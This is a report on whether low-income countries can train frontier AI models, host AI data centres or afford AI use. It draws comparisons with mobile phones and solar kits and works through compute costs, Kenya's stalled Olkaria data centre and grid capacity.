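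These systems did not replace the electricity that factories need. *Small Off-Grid Solar Systems Displace Kerosene* (Aklin, Bayer and colleagues, 2017), a review of four trials, points out that small systems can't run refrigerators, machinery or irrigation pumps, and that heavy users pay more per unit for small-scale solar than for power from the grid or a large mini-grid. The Kenyan customers Lang studied used about 50 watt-hours on a day when they had access, roughly what it takes to boil half a litre of water. A village maize mill with a five-kilowatt motor would use as much in an hour as one of these homes used in a hundred such days.

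In South Asia, off-grid solar has been partly a stopgap. Sales there fell by 29% in 2025, largely because the grid now reaches most homes in India and Bangladesh. Unlike mobile phone users, who rarely went on to get a landline, people with solar lamps still wanted a grid connection.

Charging a phone takes only 10 to 20 watt-hours, so even a modest home solar system can power a phone that connects to an AI model hosted elsewhere. Running large models locally takes far more electricity.

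### Five conditions for a leapfrog

Phones, mobile money and solar power suggest five conditions that help a country skip a stage. Three cases are too few to show that all five are necessary, or that they are enough together. It is also easy to find conditions that fit cases whose outcomes are already known. The list is therefore more useful as a set of questions to ask about a new technology than as a law.

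1. The technology works with what users already have. M-Pesa ran on basic phones, and ordinary shopkeepers became its agents. By contrast, the charger in the Rwandan solar kit did not fit some of the phones that were common in the villages, and the panel was too weak to charge everything in a day. The lamp and panel had passed a World Bank programme's quality tests, but in a laboratory.

2. People can buy it in small, cheap units. Kenyan solar customers typically bought six days of power at a time. The Tanzanian lamp came in four instalments of about $9, which was evidently still too much at once, because no household in the sample bought it at full price. It would have paid for itself in about two years.

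3. It relieves the constraint that binds, meaning the shortage that is actually holding people back. Many Kenyan families lacked a cheap way to get money from relatives in a crisis, and M-Pesa provided one. The Indian village grids provided light, but people did not start businesses, presumably because they also lacked customers, capital or enough power for machines. A technology can therefore spread widely without making people much richer, and a large number of users is weak evidence that it has.

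4. Other countries can make the expensive parts, or many users can share them. Rwanda did not need a solar-cell factory for its villagers to have lamps. A rural electricity grid is much harder to import, because someone has to put up the poles and wires on the spot, and in remote areas only a few homes share each line. In 2009 the World Bank put the cost at $730 to $1,450 per rural connection, against $30 for the Rwandan kit.

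5. Local rules and organisations let it spread. Kenya's central bank let a phone company run mobile money, while Nigeria's for years did not. Good rules are not enough if nobody can run the service, as Yavuz and colleagues show with two village electricity schemes. On a Kenyan mini-grid, customers paid late until the operators switched to prepaid meters, after which 97% of payments came in on time. In Senegal, another lower-middle-income country, donors covered most of the cost of building village grids, and customers' bills were supposed to keep them running. The village committee that was meant to collect the money stopped working after disputes over late payments, maintenance and who got how much electricity, and some households lost their supply.

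## Could a low-income country train a frontier model?

No low-income country can realistically train a frontier model now, and it is getting harder because the cost of a frontier training run is growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the non-profit institute Epoch AI. Poor countries got phones and solar lamps cheaply because companies elsewhere had already paid for the research and the factories, but a country that trains its own frontier model has to pay the development costs itself. Training a weaker model, some way behind the frontier, is more feasible, and a few countries richer than these have done it.

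### What the money buys

Research staff can cost as much as chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the cost of developing several models, including GPT-4. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost, AI chips for 23 to 32%, other server components for 15 to 22%, the network linking the servers for 9 to 13%, and energy for 2 to 6%.

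The best public estimate of what a single large training run costs is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, including the building and power, which brings the total to roughly $490 million. The estimate relies largely on xAI's vague public statements, so it could be far off.

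The run also used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which is a steady 130 megawatts over 100 days. That is nearly as much as the 10.2 million solar kits that GOGLA's members sold in 2025 could produce together in full sun. But at the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch assumes, the electricity would cost only $25 million to $62 million. Cheap hydropower would therefore save a country like Ethiopia little, and finding 130 megawatts of spare power would be harder than paying for it.

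The final training run is also the smaller part of the computing bill. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data, and models it never released.

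Developers experiment before a big training run because mistakes in one are expensive. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says a company wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits to a large run. Money alone does not guarantee a better model. xAI used more data in Grok 4's initial training than any developer had used before, yet testers did not find the model markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements in method that other companies had found.

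Data is the hardest cost to estimate. Developers collect a lot of text from the web for free, but they also buy licences, pay experts to write and grade answers, and use compute to generate artificial examples.

### Two thousand chips for twenty years

A simple rule, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

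Parameters are the values inside the model, mostly its weights. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It does about four more to work out how to correct each parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the rule applies only to the active parameters.

The time a run takes is then

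time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is usually 30 to 50% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Suppose a low-income country obtains 2,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. That would be a lot for such a country; the cluster Cassava Technologies planned for Cape Town was to start with about 3,000. At 40% utilisation, the 2,000 chips would do a total of 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 625 million seconds, or about 20 years.

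That is the size of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists by name. (Epoch's count of chip-hours for Grok 4 would give 14 years, because it implies that each chip does more work.) But Grok 4 is well over a year old, and the compute used in frontier runs has been growing fivefold a year. If that trend has held, a record run one year after Grok 4 would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same 2,000 chips a century. This is an extrapolation, since companies now publish very little about their largest runs.

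Nobody would start a 20-year run, because waiting for better chips would be faster. Chips have recently offered about 49% more performance per dollar each year. If that continued, a country that waited five years and then bought new chips with the same money would finish in under eight years, including the wait. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest run worth starting. To train Grok 4 in 100 days, the country would need about 145,000 of the chips in the example. If they were $30,000 each, they would cost more than $4 billion, not including a building to house them.

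### How much the leaders spend

The World Bank projects that capital spending by five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will total $775 billion in 2026. Its chart compares this with the economies of countries such as Argentina, at $681 billion, and South Africa, at $427 billion, but includes no low-income country. The IMF estimates that output in 2025 was roughly $110 billion in Ethiopia, $65 billion in Uganda and $15 billion in Rwanda. At the projected rate, the five companies would spend the equivalent of Rwanda's annual output in about a week.

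The comparison is a bit unfair because much of that money pays for computers that answer customers' questions or do ordinary cloud work. A country that wanted to train one model wouldn't need to match that spending, and it could rent computers instead of buying them. The leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

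OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing in 2024 is a better yardstick, and a low-income country has raised that kind of money before. Ethiopia spent roughly $5 billion on the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, but over 14 years, and the dam should produce electricity for decades. By contrast, OpenAI began withdrawing GPT-4.5, one product of its spending, from its API within months of launch. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research computing was then on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025. By 2026 the sums were far larger. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September, presumably including the cost of serving customers.

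### What about DeepSeek?

The best argument that a poor country could still do this is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at $2 each. Training took about eight weeks on 2,048 chips, only slightly more than the 2,000 in the example above.

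DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter used per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around 150 times fewer than Grok 4.

DeepSeek's report also said that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure left out salaries too, and was calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips by the hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek later reported spending only $294,000 on the further training that produced its reasoning model R1, but that figure excludes the cost of building V3, the model it started from.

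Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has never published an official figure for its training costs. In November 2025 CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's team replied on Reddit that the number was not official, and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it went to research and experiments.

Two other Chinese companies provide better evidence, because they had to disclose their spending when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs made up about 23% of MiniMax's total and 12% of Z.ai's. A follower should need fewer experiments than a leader, since it can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' answers or learn from them that something is possible. Final runs should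 therefore take up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's 10%, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

A low-income country could conceivably spend this much. MiniMax's $141 million is about 1% of Rwanda's annual output. But that figure excludes salaries, and it bought only a temporary position behind the frontier in 2025. Several companies also let anyone download models of this class for free, so Rwanda can already have most of what MiniMax paid for. A government would need a strong reason to spend 1% of national output on training its own model.

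Cheaper training also helps the leaders. DeepSeek published many of its methods, and a company with a hundred times as many chips can apply them at a hundred times the scale. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, while the compute used at the frontier keeps growing. Each year, a country with a fixed budget for chips can buy about one and a half times as much compute as the year before, but frontier runs use five times as much, so the share of a frontier run it can afford shrinks by a factor of more than three.

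If each extra dollar of training adds less than the one before, as Grok 4's modest lead might suggest, a model trained with 1/150 of the compute of a frontier model may still be good enough for a clinic or a tax office. That is a good reason to use such models, whoever makes them, but it doesn't bring a low-income country closer to training a frontier model.

### AI that helps to build AI

The leaders may also pull further ahead by using their own models for research. When OpenAI gave its AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to its report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The median researcher there was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about twice the average annual income in a country at the very top of the low-income group.

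Google DeepMind was more cautious, reporting in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. In October, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

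The reports conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI counted tasks that agents completed, while Google DeepMind measured how fast its models were improving. A laboratory can hand half of its short tasks to agents and still move at the same pace if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

How much AI agents would help a low-income country depends on which shortage is slowing research down. If it is a shortage of researchers, agents could in principle help Malawi more than California, because Malawi has so few. If it is a shortage of chips for experiments, agents will mainly help those who already have the chips. Even if researchers are the main shortage, leading AI developers can use their newest models before anyone else, and they pay what the models cost to run instead of the list price.

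### What smaller builders have made

The World Bank's three examples of models built outside the leading countries differ widely in scale. InkubaLM, from upper-middle-income South Africa, has about 0.4 billion parameters. Lelapa AI trained it on 2.4 billion tokens, 1.9 billion of them in African languages and the rest in English and French. By the rule, one pass through that text takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single modern chip could do in an afternoon. Lelapa AI mainly needed linguists, engineers and text, and a low-income country with a good university might manage a similar project.

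Sarvam AI is in India, a lower-middle-income country. It began with a 2-billion-parameter model in 2024 and introduced models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026, all trained from scratch. The Indian government gave the company access to 4,096 H100 chips for the work. Running continuously for six months at 40% utilisation, those chips would do about a twentieth of the operations used to train Grok 4. India has an economy of roughly $4 trillion and one of the world's largest supplies of software engineers, but the project its government backed is well short of the frontier.

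The United Arab Emirates, a high-income country, got closest. In 2023 its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 chips. It was among the best open-weight models at the time but was behind GPT-4. The institute's later Falcon models have mostly been much smaller; the largest in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

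Here is how long the imaginary cluster of 2,000 chips would take to train some of these models, by the rule:

| Model | Year | Operations | Time on 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | 2024 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 8 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 weeks |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 years |

The times are theoretical, and in practice nobody could spread a model as small as InkubaLM over 2,000 chips. But they show how little we can learn about a model from the phrase "trained from scratch".

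By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took. American and Chinese developers made 30 of them, the French company Mistral made two, and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one.

### Researchers who leave

Even a country that found the money would have to recruit skilled researchers and keep them. The World Bank describes how AI talent gathers in a few places because skilled researchers attract companies and investors, which attract more researchers. The San Francisco Bay Area is still the main centre.

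India's experience suggests how hard it is to keep AI researchers at home. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) found that, among researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, nearly all those from India had gone abroad in 2019, and about one in five had stayed by 2022. India has large technology companies and well-known engineering institutes, and few low-income countries have either. Pay abroad makes it even harder to keep researchers. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, more than MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

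The loss from emigration is partly offset by people who come back or build things at home from abroad. Moustapha Cissé, a Senegalese researcher who had worked for Facebook in Paris, founded a master's programme in machine intelligence that opened in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, in 2018 and was paid for by Facebook and Google. Its graduates can adapt models for Rwandan clinics or schools without a giant cluster. But those who want to work on frontier models will have to leave Rwanda as long as the experiments happen elsewhere.

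### Could countries pool their money?

A single low-income country is a small buyer, so a regional programme seems the obvious answer. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, leaders proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Velasco and colleagues list it among several new sources of money. Another is Current AI, a coalition of governments, charities and companies that started with $400 million for public datasets and open tools.

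If the $60 billion arrived, it would exceed the cost of one of the largest American data centres, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana for about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the fund is a proposal, and its backers intend it to pay for research, start-ups and governance as well as infrastructure. It also equals about four weeks of capital spending by the five American companies. Current AI's $400 million would not have covered Grok 4's final training run.

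A joint fund would also struggle to keep pace with rising training costs. Velasco and colleagues studied nine international funds, including the vaccine alliance Gavi. They recommend that donors replenish a fund every three to five years, that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, and that independent experts review each proposal. These rules make sense for vaccines, but if AI training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a sum that pays for a whole frontier run today will pay for about a fortieth of one in three years, the shortest recommended gap between replenishments. The members would also have to agree on which country got the data centre. Most would need to do basic planning first, since the World Bank found that only one low-income country, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

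Velasco and colleagues want countries to move step by step from adopting AI to adapting it and eventually to inventing, rather than race to the frontier. Pooling resources makes more sense for this gradual approach, because neighbouring countries often share languages, crops and diseases, and could split the cost of collecting data on them. The World Bank's two examples of regional models, Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, both build on open models that others had trained. If a region wanted to train its own, $400 million would cover nearly three years of MiniMax's research computing at its 2025 level, but not the cost of MiniMax's engineers.

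## Do countries need AI data centres of their own, and can their grids carry them?

A low-income country doesn't need an AI data centre of its own to use AI or adapt it, because most of that work can run on computers abroad. A nearby data centre would mainly offer quicker responses and more legal control. But the largest ones planned for Africa would use more electricity than some countries can generate. Most low-income countries could power only a small cluster of chips, and many would do better to rent chips abroad or share them with neighbours.

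### Where the AI chips are

Customers who rent computing power from a big cloud company must choose a region, a group of linked data centres near a particular city. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, used these regions to map the world's AI chips. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer menus of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to see which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and customers could rent AI chips in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries.

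The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. Seventeen countries had Nvidia's A100 or H100, launched in 2020 and 2023, which were suitable for training. The researchers called this group the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the V100, a 2017 chip that can still run finished models but may be too slow for training. The rest of the world was the "Compute Desert". The names follow the usual division between rich North and poor South, although India was in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South.

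By the World Bank's income groups at the time, 59 of the 101 regions with AI chips were in high-income countries, 39 were in upper-middle-income countries (27 of them in China), and three were in India, a lower-middle-income country. None was in a low-income country. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) also found that high-income countries dominate computing infrastructure. Africa has 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

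The same team later repeated the count with three European companies added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. South Africa was the only African country on the list, and Brazil the only South American one. Argentina, Chile and Peru, which were on the 2023 list with V100s, had dropped off, presumably because the companies had retired those chips or the researchers no longer counted them.

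Both censuses count places and types of chip, but not the number of chips, which the companies keep secret, so a region with 50 chips counts the same as one with 50,000. The ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type, so chips are probably more concentrated in the United States than the counts suggest. The censuses also leave out government supercomputers, companies' private clusters and smaller cloud providers, so a country in the Compute Desert may still have some AI chips.

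### Who owns the data centres and makes the chips

Who controls a data centre depends only partly on where it is. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, look at three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

Far fewer countries have much control at the second level. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. At the third level, nearly every country depends on Nvidia, an American company whose chips are mostly made in Taiwan. South Africa therefore has AI compute on its territory but little control at the other two levels.

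This result is partly due to the study's method. The study covers nine cloud companies, all American, Chinese or European, so no African country could have done well on ownership, whatever its own companies had built. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter in their home markets.

Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can use warrants to demand data that an American company holds in any country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. A government that persuades one of these companies to build locally gains some legal power over the data centre, but has to share that power with the US government.

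### What changes when the computer is nearby

Using a distant data centre adds a short delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the data centre is 10,000 kilometres of cable away, a question and its reply spend about a tenth of a second in the fibre. Network equipment adds a bit more. A nurse who waits several seconds for a model to write its answer will hardly notice. The delay matters more for voice assistants, because even short pauses make a conversation awkward.

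Training can run almost anywhere because no user is waiting for a reply. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that developers outside the United States could usually send their training jobs there without much loss of performance, so cloud companies had little reason to spread their best chips across countries. Older chips, which are still good enough for inference (running a trained model to answer users), were spread more evenly because being close to users matters more for that work. A country that wants only a few chips of its own should probably use them for inference.

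Nearby chips are not necessarily cheaper. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) quotes Sarah Rees, whose company tracks the price of renting AI chips. In May 2026 an H100 cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a world average of $7.32. (Both are far above the $2 that Epoch AI used to estimate the cost of Grok 4, presumably because large customers get much better rates.)

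Rees blames limited supply and expensive energy for the price gap of more than $6 an hour, but energy can explain only a small part of it. She says a training chip can draw over 1,200 watts, which at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour costs roughly 24 cents an hour. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that, electricity would cost about 50 cents an hour. If limited supply accounts for most of the gap, more chips in Africa could bring prices down, but until then a researcher in Kigali can get nearly twice as much computing for the same money by renting elsewhere.

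Hosting data centres also gives a government some power over what runs on the chips. It could, for example, require developers to have a model audited before training it there. Such a rule would work better in a country with a large share of the world's chips, because developers who disliked it could easily avoid a country with only a few. For a poor country, the stronger legal reason to host is to keep sensitive records, such as medical files, under the jurisdiction of its own courts.

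Local researchers benefit from a domestic data centre only if they can get time on its machines. A foreign company may sell all its capacity to banks and phone companies, and a university that can't afford to rent the chips gains nothing from having them nearby. An engineer can learn to fine-tune a model on a rented chip located anywhere. Building and running a large cluster is harder to learn from a distance, but that work requires relatively few people.

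### Kenya's plan for Olkaria

Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, has tried to attract a very large data centre to a fairly small grid. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion plan to build one at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres from Nairobi where underground steam drives turbines. The data centre would host an East African region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

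That October, G42 signed an agreement with a Kenyan company, EcoCloud. The data centre would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1,000, according to Zawya. Kenya's power stations can produce roughly 3,000 megawatts, and Capmad's *Kenya* puts peak demand in December 2025 at 2,439 megawatts. The first stage would therefore have needed power equal to about 4% of that peak, and the full data centre 41%. A 2025 industry report estimated that all the data centres operating in East Africa used only 30 megawatts.

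The partners had aimed to open the data centre in May 2026, but by September 2025 they had not broken ground. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that Kenya's technology ministry had asked the Treasury to release funding for the project but had not received approval. In spring 2026 Ruto blamed the delay on a lack of electricity, saying that to switch on the data centre, "we would need to shut off power for half the country."

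Ruto was exaggerating somewhat, and his remark applies only to the full gigawatt. He was also arguing for raising Kenya's capacity to 10,000 megawatts by 2030, and he faces an election in 2027. The first 100 megawatts would have fitted within the country's nominal spare capacity, but power stations can't all run at full output all the time, and Kenya was already short of power. Herbling (2026), in *Kenya Plans $2.9 Billion Gas Power Plant Near Mombasa Port*, reports that the country urgently needs another 300 megawatts by 2027.

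The companies and the government also disagreed about money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and that talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as they wanted. Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency, told a conference that G42 had wanted guarantees for the whole expansion to a gigawatt. In his view, this would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers" for a private investment.

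The request suggests that the companies doubted they would find enough other customers. If so, more power stations alone would not have saved the project.

Quartz (2026) reported that John Tanui, the senior civil servant at Kenya's information ministry, said in May 2026 that the data centre project was still active. Bloomberg's sources thought the partners might scale it back. In September, Microsoft appointed a specialist in government relations to run its East African business. In *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, Whitehead (2026) still called the data centre the company's most stalled African project.

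Smaller projects in Kenya have got further. Nxtra, part of the phone company Airtel Africa, is building a 44-megawatt data centre near Nairobi for about $150 million. Its completion date has slipped to July 2027.

### A floating power station in Mombasa

Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, has proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in the port of Mombasa that would run on its own gas-fired power station instead of Kenya's grid. The turbines would come from the American company GE Vernova and sit on a barge, according to Mwanaspoti's *Greek firm Amaco partners with US energy giant*. Seawater would help cool the computers, and several undersea internet cables come ashore nearby. The project still needs approval, after which construction could take 28 months, Amaco's chief executive told Wanzala (2026) in *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*.

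Amaco has not announced how much computing its proposed offshore data centre in Kenya would offer. Mwangi, in *Kenya’s $1.5 billion offshore AI data centre proposal*, advises treating the investment as an idea under discussion. He points out that Kenya could end up with a reliable private power system for computers and a weaker public one for everyone else. The barge would burn imported gas, while most of Kenya's electricity comes from renewable sources. Amaco says it could sell surplus power to the grid, but nobody has agreed the terms.

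Like a household solar kit, the barge would avoid relying on a weak grid, but the data centre would still need customers. Amaco's chief executive says several companies are interested in building there. Microsoft and G42 still wanted a government guarantee, even though they have far better connections to potential customers.

### How much power does each chip need?

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, has started on a much smaller scale. It recently launched a site with 2,000 AI chips in Cape Town, in upper-middle-income South Africa. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that the site is already at full capacity and that Cassava is asking American and Middle Eastern investors for up to $1 billion, mostly to buy more chips, though the talks may not lead to a deal.

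Boyd Chislett, an executive at Cassava's South African business, said in November 2026 that Africa would need over 100 megawatts to run 40,000 chips, as Tredger (2026), in *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*, reports. That works out as

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 40,000 chips = 2.5 kilowatts per chip

This includes cooling and other equipment as well as the chip. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 comes to about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 chip, but newer chips draw more power. A chip that uses 2.5 kilowatts all day consumes as much electricity as 1,200 of the Kenyan solar homes that Lang studied.

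Rwanda, one of the better-organised low-income countries for AI, has a total generating capacity of about 406 megawatts. The table shows how much of that capacity different numbers of chips would use, with Kenya's peak demand for comparison.

| Chips | Power | Share of Rwanda's capacity | Share of Kenya's peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cassava's Cape Town site) | 5 MW | 1% | 0.2% |
| 40,000 (Chislett's example) | 100 MW | 25% | 4% |
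| 400,000 (Olkaria at full size) | 1,000 MW | 246% | 41% |

Rwanda could probably power a copy of the Cape Town site, but it could not run 40,000 chips without new power stations. Its capacity of 406 megawatts slightly overstates what it could supply to a data centre, because that is the most its power stations could produce, and chips in a busy data centre run day and night. At $30,000 each, the $1 billion that Cassava wants would buy at most 33,000 chips, which would need about 80 megawatts.

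### Could a data centre pay for a power station?

Ethiopia may have the best case among low-income countries for hosting AI data centres. The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam has turbines for more than 5,000 megawatts, over 12 times Rwanda's total capacity, though the river doesn't carry enough water to run them all at full power year-round. Hydropower is cheap to produce once the dam is paid for. But tens of millions of Ethiopians still have no electricity at home.

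A data centre could be an anchor customer, one large enough to make a new power station worth building. A company building a geothermal plant has to borrow most of the money, and lenders want to know who will buy the power for the next 15 or 20 years. Poor households buy little power and connect slowly, whereas a data centre could buy a lot from the day it opens, and a foreign owner might pay in dollars. The new plant could also supply other customers.

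At Olkaria the roles were nearly reversed, because the data centre's owners wanted the Kenyan government to be their anchor customer. If a data centre can't sell its computing, it may not be able to pay for its electricity, and the country may be left paying for the power station. The country could eventually sell that power to someone else, though, so it would be better off with spare electricity than with spare chips.

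Idle chips are expensive because they soon go out of date. If chips keep improving as fast as they have recently, the same money would buy about seven times as much computing after five years. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs about 70 cents an hour if it runs all the time. If customers use it for only a fifth of the time, each useful hour costs about $3.40, before electricity, staff and the building. Renting an H100 abroad would cost less than that, at least at the rates large customers pay.

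This also limits one of Kenya's ideas for easing the strain on the grid. Okoth said the government had pushed for tariffs that encourage heavy users to take power at off-peak times. A steel mill could shift some work to the night, but if a data centre ran for only eight hours a day, its chips would cost three times as much per hour of use, which would probably outweigh any saving on electricity.

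Cassava's site in Cape Town is full, which is some evidence against the fear that chips would sit idle. But South Africa has large banks, phone companies and universities, and 2,000 chips is a modest number for them to use. Demand in Malawi or Burundi would be much smaller.

Data centres also employ few people for their cost. Mwangi argues that they contribute to the wider economy mainly through the businesses that use them. Those businesses could often use a foreign data centre just as well, so only benefits that depend on location, such as shorter delays or new local expertise, count in favour of building one at home.

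Whether households lose out depends largely on whether a data centre brings new power with it. In South Africa, the data centre company Teraco is building a 120-megawatt solar farm, but Awonusi (2026) points out in *The grid inside the grid* that its electricity will still travel to Johannesburg and Cape Town over the national network. In May 2026 community groups challenged plans for two other data centres in Cape Town, which could need up to 160 megawatts between them. They said the applications gave too little information about electricity, water and emissions. Awonusi wants governments to publish the terms of such projects and require investors to help pay for the shared grid, but doesn't oppose the projects themselves. Conditions like these are easier to impose before construction, although a government that badly wants the investment may not press for them.

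### Sharing chips or subsidising them

Governments can support AI computing without building a large data centre themselves. India subsidises computing, as TechRepublic's *Global Divide* notes, and Sarvam AI has benefited. A government that subsidises chip users avoids owning machines that nobody wants and can stop paying if the projects fail. But the money may go abroad if there are no local chips to rent.

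Several European governments share LUMI, a supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips in the Finnish town of Kajaani. Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain that most large clusters have been shared because such expensive machines have to stay busy to be worth the money. A few neighbouring countries in East Africa could share a smaller machine, located wherever electricity was most plentiful. Researchers in the other countries would use it over the internet. Those countries would have to trust the host, which would have legal power over the site and could give its own users priority in a crisis.

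Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for pooling computing power on political grounds. A country with no computing of its own can write rules for AI, but the foreign company that controls the machines can ignore them when they matter most. On this view, a small shared cluster would help even if countries still ran most of their AI abroad, because they would have a fallback. It could keep the most important services going for a while, though probably not everything people had come to rely on.

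Larger economies can afford their own computing for modest AI models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico, both upper-middle-income countries, could set up enough H100 chips to train a usable model for $8 million to $14 million. Older A100s would cost $19 million to $32 million, because the countries would need more of them. The study recommends that governments treat such clusters as a public good. For Rwanda, $14 million is only about 0.1% of annual output, but the country has far fewer researchers than Brazil or Mexico to use the chips.

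Many governments run their public computing schemes with the big cloud companies, so the computing still happens on private machines. That may be enough for a poor country whose main aim is to get people using AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fast adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier.

Renting is the easiest way to start small. At the average world price that Rees reported, $1 million a year would pay for about 16 H100s running day and night, or eight at the African price. That is far too few to handle a whole country's AI queries. But a model as small as InkubaLM needs only one chip, and a university group that wants to fine-tune a small model for local clinics would seldom need more than a few at a time. If demand turned out to be low, the government could rent fewer chips the next year.

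## Can people with little money, power or bandwidth use AI?

People can use AI on very little money if they have a phone, a way to charge it and a signal, because answering a typical question now costs a small fraction of a cent. But only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, and cheaper AI doesn't fix much of what keeps the rest offline, such as the price of a handset or not knowing how to use one. The most demanding AI work also still costs far more than almost anyone there could pay.

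### What one answer costs

Asking an AI model a question by phone creates two costs, one for computing and one for mobile data. Providers usually charge one price for each token the model reads and a higher price for each token it writes, so

cost of an answer = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price) + (data sent × price of data)

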